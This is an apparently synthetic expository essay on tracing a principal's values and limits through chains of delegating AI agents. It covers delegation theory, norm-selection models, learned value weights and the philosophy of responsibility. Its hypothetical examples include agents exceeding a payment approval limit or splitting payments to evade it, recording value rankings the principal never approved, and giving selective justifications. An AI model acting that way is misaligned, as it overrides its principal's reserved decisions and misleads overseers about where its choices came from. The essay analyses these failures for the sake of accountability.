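# Tracing human values through chains of autonomous agents

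## What is delegated, and what it means to trace it

Delegating means getting someone else to do part of what one wants done. People delegate to assistants, lawyers and firms, and increasingly to software agents, which write code, answer customers, compare products and in some cases pass part of the work to other agents. Instructions are rarely complete, so whoever takes on the task has to decide some points alone, such as which supplier counts as decent or when to stop and ask. The right decision often depends on what the person who first delegated the task cares about. Researchers in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law have therefore asked whether anyone can still connect the final action to that person's values, and who is accountable if it does harm.

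### Agents and chains

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call such a system an agent only if it repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect one another's behaviour. The link between them may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit.

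A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Reid and colleagues also define the principal as the party who ultimately owns the agent's actions. That is a sensible rule for a company running its own agents, but it settles by definition who answers for a result, a question the first meaning leaves open.

A delegation chain runs from a principal through one or more agents to the agent that acts. A handoff is a step at which one agent passes a task to the next. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing systems of agents, writes the chain as a list $[p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k]$, where $p_0$ is the originating principal and $p_i$ is the agent at depth $i$. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

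Suppose a customer asks an assistant to buy office supplies. She prefers suppliers with good labour conditions, and she wants to approve any payment above 200 euros. The assistant passes the work to a search agent, which looks for products and suppliers, and to a purchasing agent, which places the orders and pays. The customer is the principal and the assistant is the orchestrator. The purchasing agent may see only the assistant's version of the customer's request.

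This arrangement is somewhat ahead of ordinary commercial practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception is coding tools, which start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Some customer-service systems also use a router agent to send queries to a specialist, but the router usually passes on the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The assistant in the office example rewrites and divides the request, so it has more chances to lose something.

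### Values and norms

A value is something, such as privacy or fairness, that a person or group considers important across situations and ranks against other values. A norm is a rule saying what an agent must, may or must not do in a given situation. For example, concern for workers is a value, and "do not buy from a firm that the labour inspectorate fined last year" is a norm. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, uses "norm" for both social conventions and legal rules. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, add that each agent has its own values, while norms apply to the whole society of agents. The customer's rules are narrower because they bind only the agents working for her.

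Formal models and experiments often borrow their account of values from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) distinguished ten types of value by the motivation behind each: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He assessed the theory with evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) derived the ten values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. The theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition have similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, tend to conflict.

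People differ mainly in how they rank values. In Schwartz's surveys, people rate each value as a guiding principle on a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Different rankings can lead to different actions even when the facts are the same. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident, where a preference for hedonism would more likely favour protecting the passenger, while a preference for benevolence could favour the pedestrians.

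However, a ranking of abstract values does not tell an agent what to do. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, illustrate this with uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A community supporting older people rejected that reading, because the older members would mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. This community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both groups valued fairness, but they needed different rules. The office customer's "good labour conditions" could likewise mean a certificate, wages above some threshold, or the absence of reported accidents.

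Norm selection means choosing which norms to adopt from a set of candidates, here based on someone's values. Formal models commonly treat it as a weighted choice. Montes and colleagues want agents to make this choice. A human gives the agents values in the form of concrete goals, and the agents work out which norms would best satisfy those goals, by formal reasoning or by simulating the results. The customer who leaves "good labour conditions" to her assistant delegates in a similar way but much less precisely, because she specifies neither the norms nor the concrete goals.

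### Delegating a task and delegating a goal

How much an agent gets to choose depends on the kind of delegation. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) classifies delegation by, among other things, how fully the client specifies the task, whether the contractor may delegate it further, and who checks the result. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) restates the theory and defines a task as a pair $\tau = (\alpha, g)$, where $\alpha$ is an action and $g$ is the state of the world it should bring about. $\mathit{Delegates}(A\ B\ \tau)$ means that client $A$ delegates $\tau$ to contractor $B$. A client who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and a client who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, though the client may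 not know which.

In close delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry it out, as in "order ten boxes of this paper from this shop". In open delegation, the client names only an abstract action or a result, as in "get the office what it needs for October". The contractor must then find a plan and sometimes choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the decisions left to the contractor its discretion. An instruction can also be open about timing. If the client writes "reorder when it makes sense", the contractor decides when that is.

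The theory is about plans, but choosing a plan usually involves choosing norms too. An agent that must find a decent supplier has to adopt some rule about which suppliers to exclude, whether or not anyone wrote that rule down. Longer instructions would reduce this discretion but not remove it. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that clients delegate openly partly because they do not know enough about the world to do otherwise. The customer, for example, cannot list acceptable suppliers before someone has looked for them.

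Contractors may also depart from the request in order to be useful, and Falcone and Castelfranchi grade the ways of doing so. Take the order for ten boxes of paper:

- Literal help is buying exactly those boxes.
- Overhelp is buying them and adding toner that will soon run out.
- Critical help is getting the same paper from a different shop that delivers sooner.
- Critical overhelp is changing the shop and adding the toner.
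- Hyper-critical help is buying nothing, because the storeroom is full and the customer had forgotten.

Each of these can serve her interests, and clients often welcome the initiative. Initiative causes conflict when it upsets the rest of the client's plan or when the contractor goes beyond what its role permits. An agent that pays 230 euros to get a bulk discount may save the customer money and still do something she had reserved for herself.

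If the client delegates only part of a plan, the contractor may not know the other parts, and if the delegation is open, the client may not know how the contractor carries out its part. Together, these gaps leave a plan that "nobody knows fully", in Falcone and Castelfranchi's words, although at least one agent knows each piece. The customer cannot explain why the search agent dropped a supplier, and the purchasing agent cannot explain why she wanted one with good labour conditions. To explain the purchase, a trace has to combine their accounts.

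Delegation can also differ in what it transfers besides work. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* distinguishes three kinds. In the first, an agent counts on what another will do anyway, which the other may not notice. In the second, it assigns a task that the other accepts. In the third, institutional kind, the delegator also passes on powers, resources and some responsibility or duty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that, for present-day agents, splitting a job into sub-tasks is not delegation unless someone also assigns authority and responsibility. On this view, much of what orchestrators do today is task-splitting rather than delegation.

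### The goal, the limits and the values behind them

When the office customer makes her request, she sends a goal, a limit and the values behind them down the chain. Her goal is to have the supplies. A limit is anything the principal has forbidden or reserved for her own approval, and hers is the rule about payments above 200 euros. Her preference about suppliers expresses what Schwartz would class as universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people. The approval rule might rest on security, if she fears an expensive mistake, or on self-direction, if she wants to make the larger decisions herself, but nobody can tell which from the 200-euro figure.

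Software can readily check a limit of this kind. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to control what agents may access, includes conditional delegation, under which an agent may use its authority only if a stated condition holds. One such condition is "the payment is at most 200 euros, or the customer has approved it", which a program can test before any money moves. A program cannot test for good labour conditions until someone has chosen how to measure them.

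An agent can therefore respect a limit and still fail to serve the value behind it. Two payments of 170 euros for a single order would each pass the test, yet the customer would have had no say over spending 340 euros. A purchase for 150 euros from a firm that mistreats its staff would also break no limit. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical account of delegated action, distinguishes such failures from authority violations, which are behaviour outside the granted authority. It reserves "agency loss", roughly what a principal loses by acting through someone else, for behaviour within that authority, so checks on authority alone would miss it.

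### Origin, preservation and answerability

We can ask where the goal, the limit and the value each came from, whether each still governs what the agents do, and who is responsible for the result.

| | Origin | Preservation | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: supplies for the office | Did the customer want toner, or did the assistant add it? | Does the final order match what the office needs? | Who bears the cost of toner nobody wanted? |
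| Limit: approval above 200 euros | Did she set the figure, or is it a default in the software? | Does a payment of 240 euros wait for her approval? | Who makes good a payment she never approved? |
| Value: good labour conditions | Is the preference hers or a developer's? | Does it affect which supplier gets the order? | Who must justify buying from an abusive firm? |

Traceability is the ability to establish whose value or decision led to an action, and by what steps. It usually depends on a provenance record, a stored account of who delegated what to whom, and with what authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes records of what happened from records of what caused an action, and tracing needs the second kind. *SARC* warns that when a log reduces a workflow to "the agent decided", a reader can no longer tell a delegated decision from one the agent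 made on its own.

A value can survive every handoff without having come from the principal. Suppose the assistant adds a preference for recycled paper, which the customer never mentioned, and both of the other agents follow it faithfully. The preference might have come from the company that built the assistant, from the training of the language model, or from something the assistant read while working. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, allows for both values that designers embed explicitly and values that agents take up through interaction. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) put identical items to four mainstream models, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks for an agent to carry out, and reports that the values an agent exhibits can diverge meaningfully from those of its model. This gives us reason to doubt that a model's stated values show where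 an agent's choice came from, but a divergence alone does not identify the source.

In the opposite case, a limit has a clear origin but no longer governs anything. The purchasing agent pays 240 euros without asking, although its report correctly states that the customer wants to approve payments above 200. The wording has reached the end of the chain intact and anyone can trace the rule to her, but the limit has not been preserved, because preservation requires it to control the payment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest one way intentions get lost. They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misreading near the start can pass down the line unchallenged. This is an argument by analogy, and experiments are needed to find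 out how often limits get lost at handoffs.

Even when the origin and preservation of a value are established, it can be unclear who is answerable. An agent or person is answerable if others can rightly ask it to justify an action and bear the consequences. Suppose the search agent accepts only suppliers with a labour certificate, and the order goes to a supplier whose certificate turns out to be forged. A good record would show the customer's preference, the rule the search agent chose to serve it, and the purchase that followed. It would not show whether the customer, the company running the search agent or the certifying body should answer for the money that went to an abusive employer. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) discusses an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another has acted himself, which suggests the customer is answerable. But she did not choose the rule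 and had no way to spot the forgery.

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has two meanings. Dignum uses "responsibility" to mean being in charge of something or causing it, and "accountability" to mean being answerable, blameworthy or liable for it. The two usually go together, but a machine can cause a decision that it cannot answer for. Some designers deal with this by naming a human in advance. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times. Everyone then knows whom to ask about a trade. But registering Alice as the owner does not settle the moral and legal question of whether she should bear the loss from a trade she could not have foreseen.

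Formal models, philosophical arguments, laws, and developers' rules address what should be true of such a chain and what follows if it is. Evidence about what actually happens comes from experiments with people and with language-model agents, technical records, and observation of agents in use.

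## Formal models of choosing norms from human values

Before a program can choose norms based on someone's values, people must express both the values and the norms as numbers. Researchers on multi-agent systems have developed detailed methods for doing this, usually for a regulator who sets rules for a whole society, but the same calculations would work for an assistant that has to set rules for two other agents. These models are the easiest case for tracing because they state every input explicitly. If we cannot tell whose decision led to a norm in these models, we are unlikely to do better with an agent that has no such explicit inputs.

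### Choosing a set of norms

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, start from a list of candidate norms that a regulator already finds acceptable. Their example is an airport border with five candidates:

- $n_1$: all passengers may cross the border.
- $n_2$: all passengers must register their passport.
- $n_3$: all passengers must fill in a form.
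- $n_4$: local passengers must fill in a form.
- $n_5$: visitors must fill in a form.

Among these norms, free crossing conflicts with both a compulsory passport check and a compulsory form for everyone. The passport check and the form can replace each other, so one is enough. A form for everyone also makes the separate forms for locals and visitors redundant. A set of norms is "sound" if it contains no such conflict or redundancy.

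The regulator also supplies a ranking of values and, for each norm and value, a support rate between −1 and 1. A rate of 1 means that the norm fully promotes the value, −1 that it fully demotes it, and 0 that it has no bearing on it. The program then converts the ranking into numbers by giving each value $v_i$ a utility:

$$u(v_i) = \epsilon_i + \sum_{v_j} u(v_j)$$

The sum runs over the values directly below $v_i$ in the ranking, and $\epsilon_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that prevents ties. A norm's value support is the sum of its support rates, each multiplied by the utility of the corresponding value. Each norm has a variable $x_i$, which equals 1 if the program selects the norm and 0 otherwise. Each conflicting pair becomes a constraint $x_i + x_j \le 1$. Standard optimisation software can search for the sound set with the highest total value support. The regulator may also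 include the cost of the norms and the number of candidates they cover as criteria to weigh against value support.

Serramia and colleagues tested how long this search takes. They generated 27,000 problems without values, and the hardest ones with 5,000 norms took about 280 seconds on an ordinary PC. In a further round, adding randomly generated links between norms and values raised the median time for 5,000 norms from 199 to 227 seconds. That round set every support rate to 1 and used nobody's actual values, so the results show that the computation is feasible but not whether the chosen norms serve anyone.

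The result of the border example depends on whether the program counts the demotion of values as well as their promotion. Suppose that society ranks free movement above safety, that $n_1$ fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and that the other four norms do the reverse. The paper gives two best solutions, $n_1$ with $n_4$ and $n_1$ with $n_5$. By its own formula, though, $n_4$ scores the utility of safety minus the utility of free movement, which is negative, so adding it lowers the total and $n_1$ alone should be the best solution. The published answer follows only if the program counts promotion and ignores demotion. A local passenger who had to fill in that form could not trace the requirement to society's ranking of values, because under that ranking the requirement lowers the total.

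### How far a norm serves a value

In the 2018 model the regulator simply supplies the support rates. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive them from judgements about actions. For a value $v$ and an action $a$, someone states how praiseworthy it is to do $a$, written $\alpha_v^+(a)$, and how praiseworthy it is to refrain, written $\alpha_v^-(a)$. Both lie between −1 and 1, and negative numbers mean blame. With respect to a single value, doing and refraining cannot both deserve praise, nor can both deserve blame. A promotion function then gives the degree to which a norm $n$ about that action promotes the value:

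$$p(v,n)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } a\\[2mm] \lambda\,\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ permits } a\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ forbids } a\end{cases}$$

The decision-maker picks $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a permission counts compared with an obligation.

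This version also drops the random numbers. The lowest value in the ranking gets a relevance $r(v)$ of 1, and each value above it gets the sum of the relevances below it plus one. Without ties the relevances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the top value always outweighs all the others together. The alignment of a set of norms $\Omega$ is

$$va(\Omega)=\sum_{n\in\Omega}\sum_{v\in V}p(v,n)\,r(v)$$

and the program looks for the sound set that makes this as large as possible.

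In the worked example, agents come across garbage on their way somewhere. Civility ranks above timeliness, so civility has a relevance of 2 and timeliness has 1. Permissions count as much as obligations.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up garbage that is in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Garbage may be kicked aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

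No two of these norms can be adopted together, so the program selects the duty to clean up what is in the way. We can trace each number back one step. The 0.4, for instance, comes from a judgement of 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for walking past. We cannot trace the 0.8 any further, because Serramia and colleagues made it up for the example. In a real application someone would have to decide on this number, and the model does not record who.

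They also suggest, as future work, that a program could find the change in ratings or preferences that would have made a losing norm win, to explain why it lost. With two candidate norms, we can do this by hand.

### When the designer's rating decides

Suppose the office customer had named no amount and had let the assistant choose a rule about payments. She gives control a weight of 0.6 and convenience 0.4. The assistant's designer has written two candidate norms and rated how well each serves the two values. A plain weighted sum, which has the same form as the alignment score, can illustrate how the assistant might choose between them.

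| Norm | Control (0.6) | Convenience (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every payment | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pay up to 200 euros without asking | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54 |
| The same norm, if the designer rates its effect on control at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 |

The assistant asks before every payment if the rating is 0.3, but pays up to 200 euros on its own if the rating is 0.5. The customer's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the designer. A provenance record with only her weights and the selected norm would look equally convincing in both cases.

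The designer's rating changes the selected norm only for some customers. With a rating of 0.3, asking wins whenever the customer's weight on control is above about 0.56, and with a rating of 0.5, that threshold rises to about 0.64. Our customer's weight falls between the two thresholds, so her rule depends on the designer. A customer who gave control a weight of 0.8 would get the same rule from either designer, and we could fairly trace the rule to her. One practical test of a norm's origin is therefore to vary the designer's ratings within the range that reasonable people might defend and see whether the selected norm changes.

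Most people would rank their values rather than put figures on them, and how a method converts the ranking into figures can also decide the outcome. If the customer says only that control matters more than convenience, the 2023 method gives control a relevance of 2 and convenience a relevance of 1. Asking wins by 2.0 to 1.9, even at the designer's more generous rating. Under the 2018 method, asking wins at that rating only if the random number for control exceeds 0.8 times the one for convenience. If the program draws both numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, the customer loses her say over small payments because of the random draw.

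In both models, the result also depends on the list of candidate norms, because the decision-maker provides the list and the program only selects from it. If the customer would have liked "pay up to 50 euros without asking" best, but the designer never wrote it down, the program cannot select it, however her values are weighted.

### Values learned from behaviour

One way to avoid asking people for weights is to infer the weights from what they do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this into two tasks. The first is to learn what each value means in a given setting. Experts compare pairs of action sequences and state how much better one of them serves, say, sustainability, and a neural network learns to reproduce their comparisons. The second task is to learn how much a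 particular person cares about each value. For this they use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work back from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. The algorithm gives each step a score

$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

where $R_{v_i}(s,a)$ is how well action $a$ in situation $s$ serves value $v_i$, and it adjusts the weights $w_i$ until an agent with those weights would behave as person $j$ does.

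They tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they had set. One test involved firefighters torn between professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, and proximity, which means saving as many people as possible whatever the consequences. In that test, the method estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

In the other test, Roadworld, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). One driver had true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, respectively. The method estimated these as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. But the learned weights produced the same routes as the true ones, except where two routes scored equally. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time can look like one who cares a little about the environment.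 More trips on the same roads would not have helped, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had already given the algorithm the driver's complete pattern of choices.

This hardly matters for predicting routes, but it matters for tracing because the learned weights include a value that the driver does not hold. The error can also affect which norms are chosen. Suppose a program evaluates the norm "take the route that uses less fuel, even if it is slower", and a designer rates its effects at 1.0 on sustainability, 0 on comfort and −0.3 on efficiency. The norm scores −0.20 with the true weights and just above zero with the learned weights. The program would adopt a norm that conflicts with the driver's values, and the driver's concern for the environment would be recorded as the reason.

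Learned weights also depend on units. In an example from the same paper, a traveller gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the highway wins. Measuring fuel in units twice as large would halve the sustainability scores, and the city route would win with −4.6 against −4.8. "Twice the weight" therefore has meaning only relative to the chosen scales, and the modeller usually chooses them.

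The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way, and that people choose by the listed values and consider anything else only to break a tie. If a driver avoided a street because she once had an accident there, the method would instead attribute her detour to whichever listed value fit it best. Both tests used artificial agents that satisfied these assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that experiments with real data on sequences of decisions still need to be done.

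### Values of several people

Choosing norms for a group also requires a way to combine its members' values. The 2023 paper by Serramia and colleagues does this with answers from the European Values Study, a large survey, for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The program uses two values, religion and permissiveness, to select norms that permit or forbid adoption by homosexual couples and divorce where it is justified. The researchers assume that respondents who call religion important in their lives rank it above permissiveness, and that everyone else ranks permissiveness higher. Each value's relevance is the share of respondents who rank it higher. Those respondents' answers to two survey questions, about homosexual couples as parents and about whether divorce can be justified, determine the value's judgement of the two actions.

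In Sweden, 31% of respondents count as religious. Their average judgement of adoption is 0.44 on the scale from −1 to 1, and that of the others is 0.61, so permitting adoption scores

$$0.31\times 0.44+0.69\times 0.61=0.56$$

The same sum gives 0.07 for the Czech Republic and −0.62 for Albania. The model permits both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic and forbids both in Albania. Religious Czechs judged adoption slightly negatively, at −0.09, but they make up only 22% of the sample.

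Serramia and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not defend their reading of the survey at length. Even if we accept that reading, the result does not trace back to the two values. Multiplying each group's share by its average answer and adding the products gives the average answer of the whole sample, apart from people who skipped a question. Dividing the respondents by height would therefore have produced the same scores. The norm comes from people's views on homosexual parents and divorce, and an official who attributed it to the country's permissiveness would be wrong about its origin.

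Averaging can also produce a norm that nobody involved would have chosen alone. Suppose two colleagues share the purchasing assistant. One gives control a weight of 0.9 and convenience 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The candidate norms are "ask before every payment" (rated 1 on control and 0 on convenience), "never ask" (0 and 1) and "pay up to 50 euros without asking" (0.6 and 0.6). Alone, the first colleague would get "ask before every payment" and the second "never ask". Averaging their weights gives 0.5 for each value, so the 50-euro rule wins with a score of 0.6, against 0.5 for each of the others. This may well be a fair compromise, but a complete trace would have to lead to both colleagues and to whoever decided to average their weights.

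### When members and norms change

A norm that fits a group when the group adopts it may stop fitting later. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which people and organisations act through software agents under common norms. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. The equilibrium can lapse when members join or leave, their values shift, or new technology or regulation changes the norms. The organisation can respond by revising its norms, and members by reconsidering how they rank their values. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment. Among other things, it calls for measures of misalignment that would trigger either response, and for ways to estimate the tipping points at which changed values force a new norm or a norm permanently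 changes values.

Changes in a group's membership create a fairly simple problem for tracing. Suppose five offices form a purchasing group and adopt the norm "ask before every payment" because three of them insist on it, and those three then leave. The norm's origin is still clear, but it now binds the agents of the two remaining offices, which never wanted it. A record can account for this if it lists the date of each revision and the members at the time.

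Norms can also influence values, and this is harder to handle. A customer who has had to approve every payment for a year may come to care more about control because she is used to having it. Someone who then finds that her values match the approval rule and concludes that the rule came from them has the causation backwards. Only a measurement of her values from before the rule took effect could reveal the mistake.

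The agents might also help to change the values they are supposed to represent. Ajmeri and colleagues want agents to notice persistent conflicts between values and norms and re-evaluate the order and strength of the value preferences, "querying the principal when necessary". If the agent decides when a query is necessary, it could record a new ranking as the customer's although she never saw it. They also ask that others be able to audit this reflection, but an audit would show whose ranking it was only if the log separated the changes she approved from those the agent made alone.

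### Reasons for breaking a norm

Agents sometimes have good reason to break a norm, and they could explain why by appealing to values. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents a framework called Exanna to study this. In its example, Bella comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic because masks worsen her eczema and the office is safe. A colleague who cares about health will accept the safety of the office as a reason, so Bella need not mention her eczema.

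In the simulation, 200 agents move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital and decide each time whether to wear a mask. Half value only freedom and half value only health. They learn rules of the form "if there is no infection risk and I am with a colleague, then no mask". When another agent observes them, they give the conditions of the relevant rules as a reason. An Exanna agent first removes any private detail unconnected to its own values or the observer's. The observer updates its beliefs and accepts the reason if, given those updated beliefs, it would have acted the same way. Tzeng and colleagues compared this society with one whose agents shared all their information and one whose agents shared their rules unedited. They ran each simulation ten times for 30,000 steps.

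| Average result | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of reasons accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Payoff, including others' reactions (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Proportion of private information kept back | 0 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The differences are statistically significant, except that the gap between Exanna and sharing everything in departure from goals could be due to chance. The gain in accepted reasons is small, at two percentage points. The paper prints identical effect sizes for accepted reasons and payoff, which may be a copying error, so the averages are a safer guide. The privacy result follows largely from the design, since only the Exanna agents delete private details. The agents could also all see which value the others held, which people and companies usually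 cannot.

Such a reason is partly a trace of the decision, because its conditions come from rules that the agent has learned and uses to decide. But the agent edits the reason to suit the listener, so it can give different observers different reasons for the same action, even though the action's actual origin is the same. Suppose Bella would have worn a mask if she didn't have eczema. The reason "the office is safe" is then true and acceptable, but it leaves out the eczema, which made the difference. An observer's acceptance doesn't reveal this omission, because the observer considers only whether it would have done the same.

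In the published algorithm, an agent occasionally picks an action at random to keep learning. If another agent is present, the acting agent then generates a reason from the rules that fit the action, just as it would for a deliberate choice. An observer may accept this reason even though the agent chose the action at random.

An Exanna reason is therefore a justification that may contain part of a trace. To get the rest of the trace, a designer could have the agent record the unedited rules and whether it chose the action deliberately or at random, and show observers the short version. An investigator could then test the reason by removing one condition at a time and checking whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

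### From models to working agents

We know that a norm-selection program uses its ratings because it does nothing else, but an assistant built on a language model may never list or rate candidate norms. If we asked it for its weights afterwards, it would probably supply some, but none of these formal models gives us a way to tell whether those weights affected its choice. The models also don't show how often a designer's judgement changes the result in practice. The gap between 0.56 and 0.64 in the payment example comes from invented ratings, and nobody has measured how wide such gaps are for real customers and products.

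The selection models also stop once the program has chosen a norm, so they leave out agents that reword the norm before passing it on and agents that receive it but ignore it. Simulated agents follow rules that their programmers gave them or let them learn, so a simulation can show that a mechanism works under its own assumptions, but a deployed agent may not meet those assumptions. The models are more useful as a specification of what a record must contain for anyone to trace a selected norm: the person's weights and how they were obtained, the list of candidates, each rating and who made it, and the method of combining them.

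### Does a human team always remain responsible?

Montes and colleagues, who want agents to choose norms themselves, claim that a human team always remains responsible for the encoded values. The payment example partly supports this. Somebody on the designer's team entered 0.5 instead of 0.3, and we can ask that person why. But the ranking is the customer's own, including her weight of 0.6, so the team can answer only for recording her weights correctly and for the ratings it added.

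The claim looks weaker when a program learns the values. In Roadworld the researchers chose the list of values, the algorithm and the roads, but nobody decided that the driver gives sustainability a weight of 0.148. If a team used such a method commercially, it could fairly be asked to explain why it relied on data that cannot separate fuel from time. It could not justify the weight as anyone's considered view, because it is not one. If agents re-rank values after their release, the team is responsible at most for allowing it. It is also unclear who the "human team" is when one company trains the language model, another writes the candidate norms and a third runs the assistant.

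So "always" is justified only if the claim is a rule about who should be accountable, not a finding about where the values came from. Ajmeri and colleagues propose a competing rule, which holds an agent's principal accountable for what the agent does, and more accountable as the agent becomes more autonomous. If the assistant pays 180 euros to a fraudulent supplier because a designer rated a norm at 0.5, Montes and colleagues would send the customer to the designer's team, while Ajmeri and colleagues would hold her accountable for the payment, even though she had never seen the rating.

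## Philosophical arguments about who answers for a delegated choice

Neither accountability rule includes a reason why it would be fair. Philosophers have looked for such a reason mainly in cases where a machine harms an outsider, so the office example needs to include such a case.

Suppose the search agent sends a small stationery shop thousands of stock queries in an hour. The shop's website fails for an afternoon, costing it orders. The customer only wanted supplies, and the assistant chose the search agent. The search agent's developers tested it carefully and never saw it do anything similar. The shop owner wants to know who will answer for the lost orders.

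### The responsibility gap

For some machine actions the answer may be "nobody", as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With ordinary machines, we usually know whom to ask. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because exploding is not among the things a candle is supposed to do. Instructions, whether written or simply understood, allow the user to predict what a machine will do, and in this way the maker passes control to the user. Learning machines break this arrangement:

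1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can know or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the things such machines do.

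Matthias focuses on the second premise and largely takes the third for granted. In one example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The elevator learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it can't use that proof to predict who will get stuck or when.

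The office agents fit this description only loosely, because a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it works for a customer. But Matthias also points out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. The agents will also come across websites and messages that no developer has seen. The second premise may therefore still hold for the agents, though for a different reason.

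The first premise is harder to defend because it doesn't specify when the person must have had control. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but treats this separately. If people can answer for putting a machine to work, perhaps they can also answer for what it then does.

### Answering for the decision to delegate

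In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that people can be responsible for such harms. She accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge without being negligent, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control at that moment, but we still hold her responsible because she chose to drink and then to drive.

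Porter extends this reasoning to harm that someone causes through another agent. She argues that people who delegate a task to a system are as responsible for the consequences of its behaviour as if they had acted personally, because they start the task and the system carries it out in their place and with their authority. Starting the task would not be enough by itself. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious, because the players do not act in the organiser's name.

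Several people take part in the decision to delegate. Developers judge that the system is ready, regulators approve it, and a user hands it a task. Porter calls all of them principals, a broader use of the word than in the office example. Each has to answer for their part in the decision and for the harm that follows.

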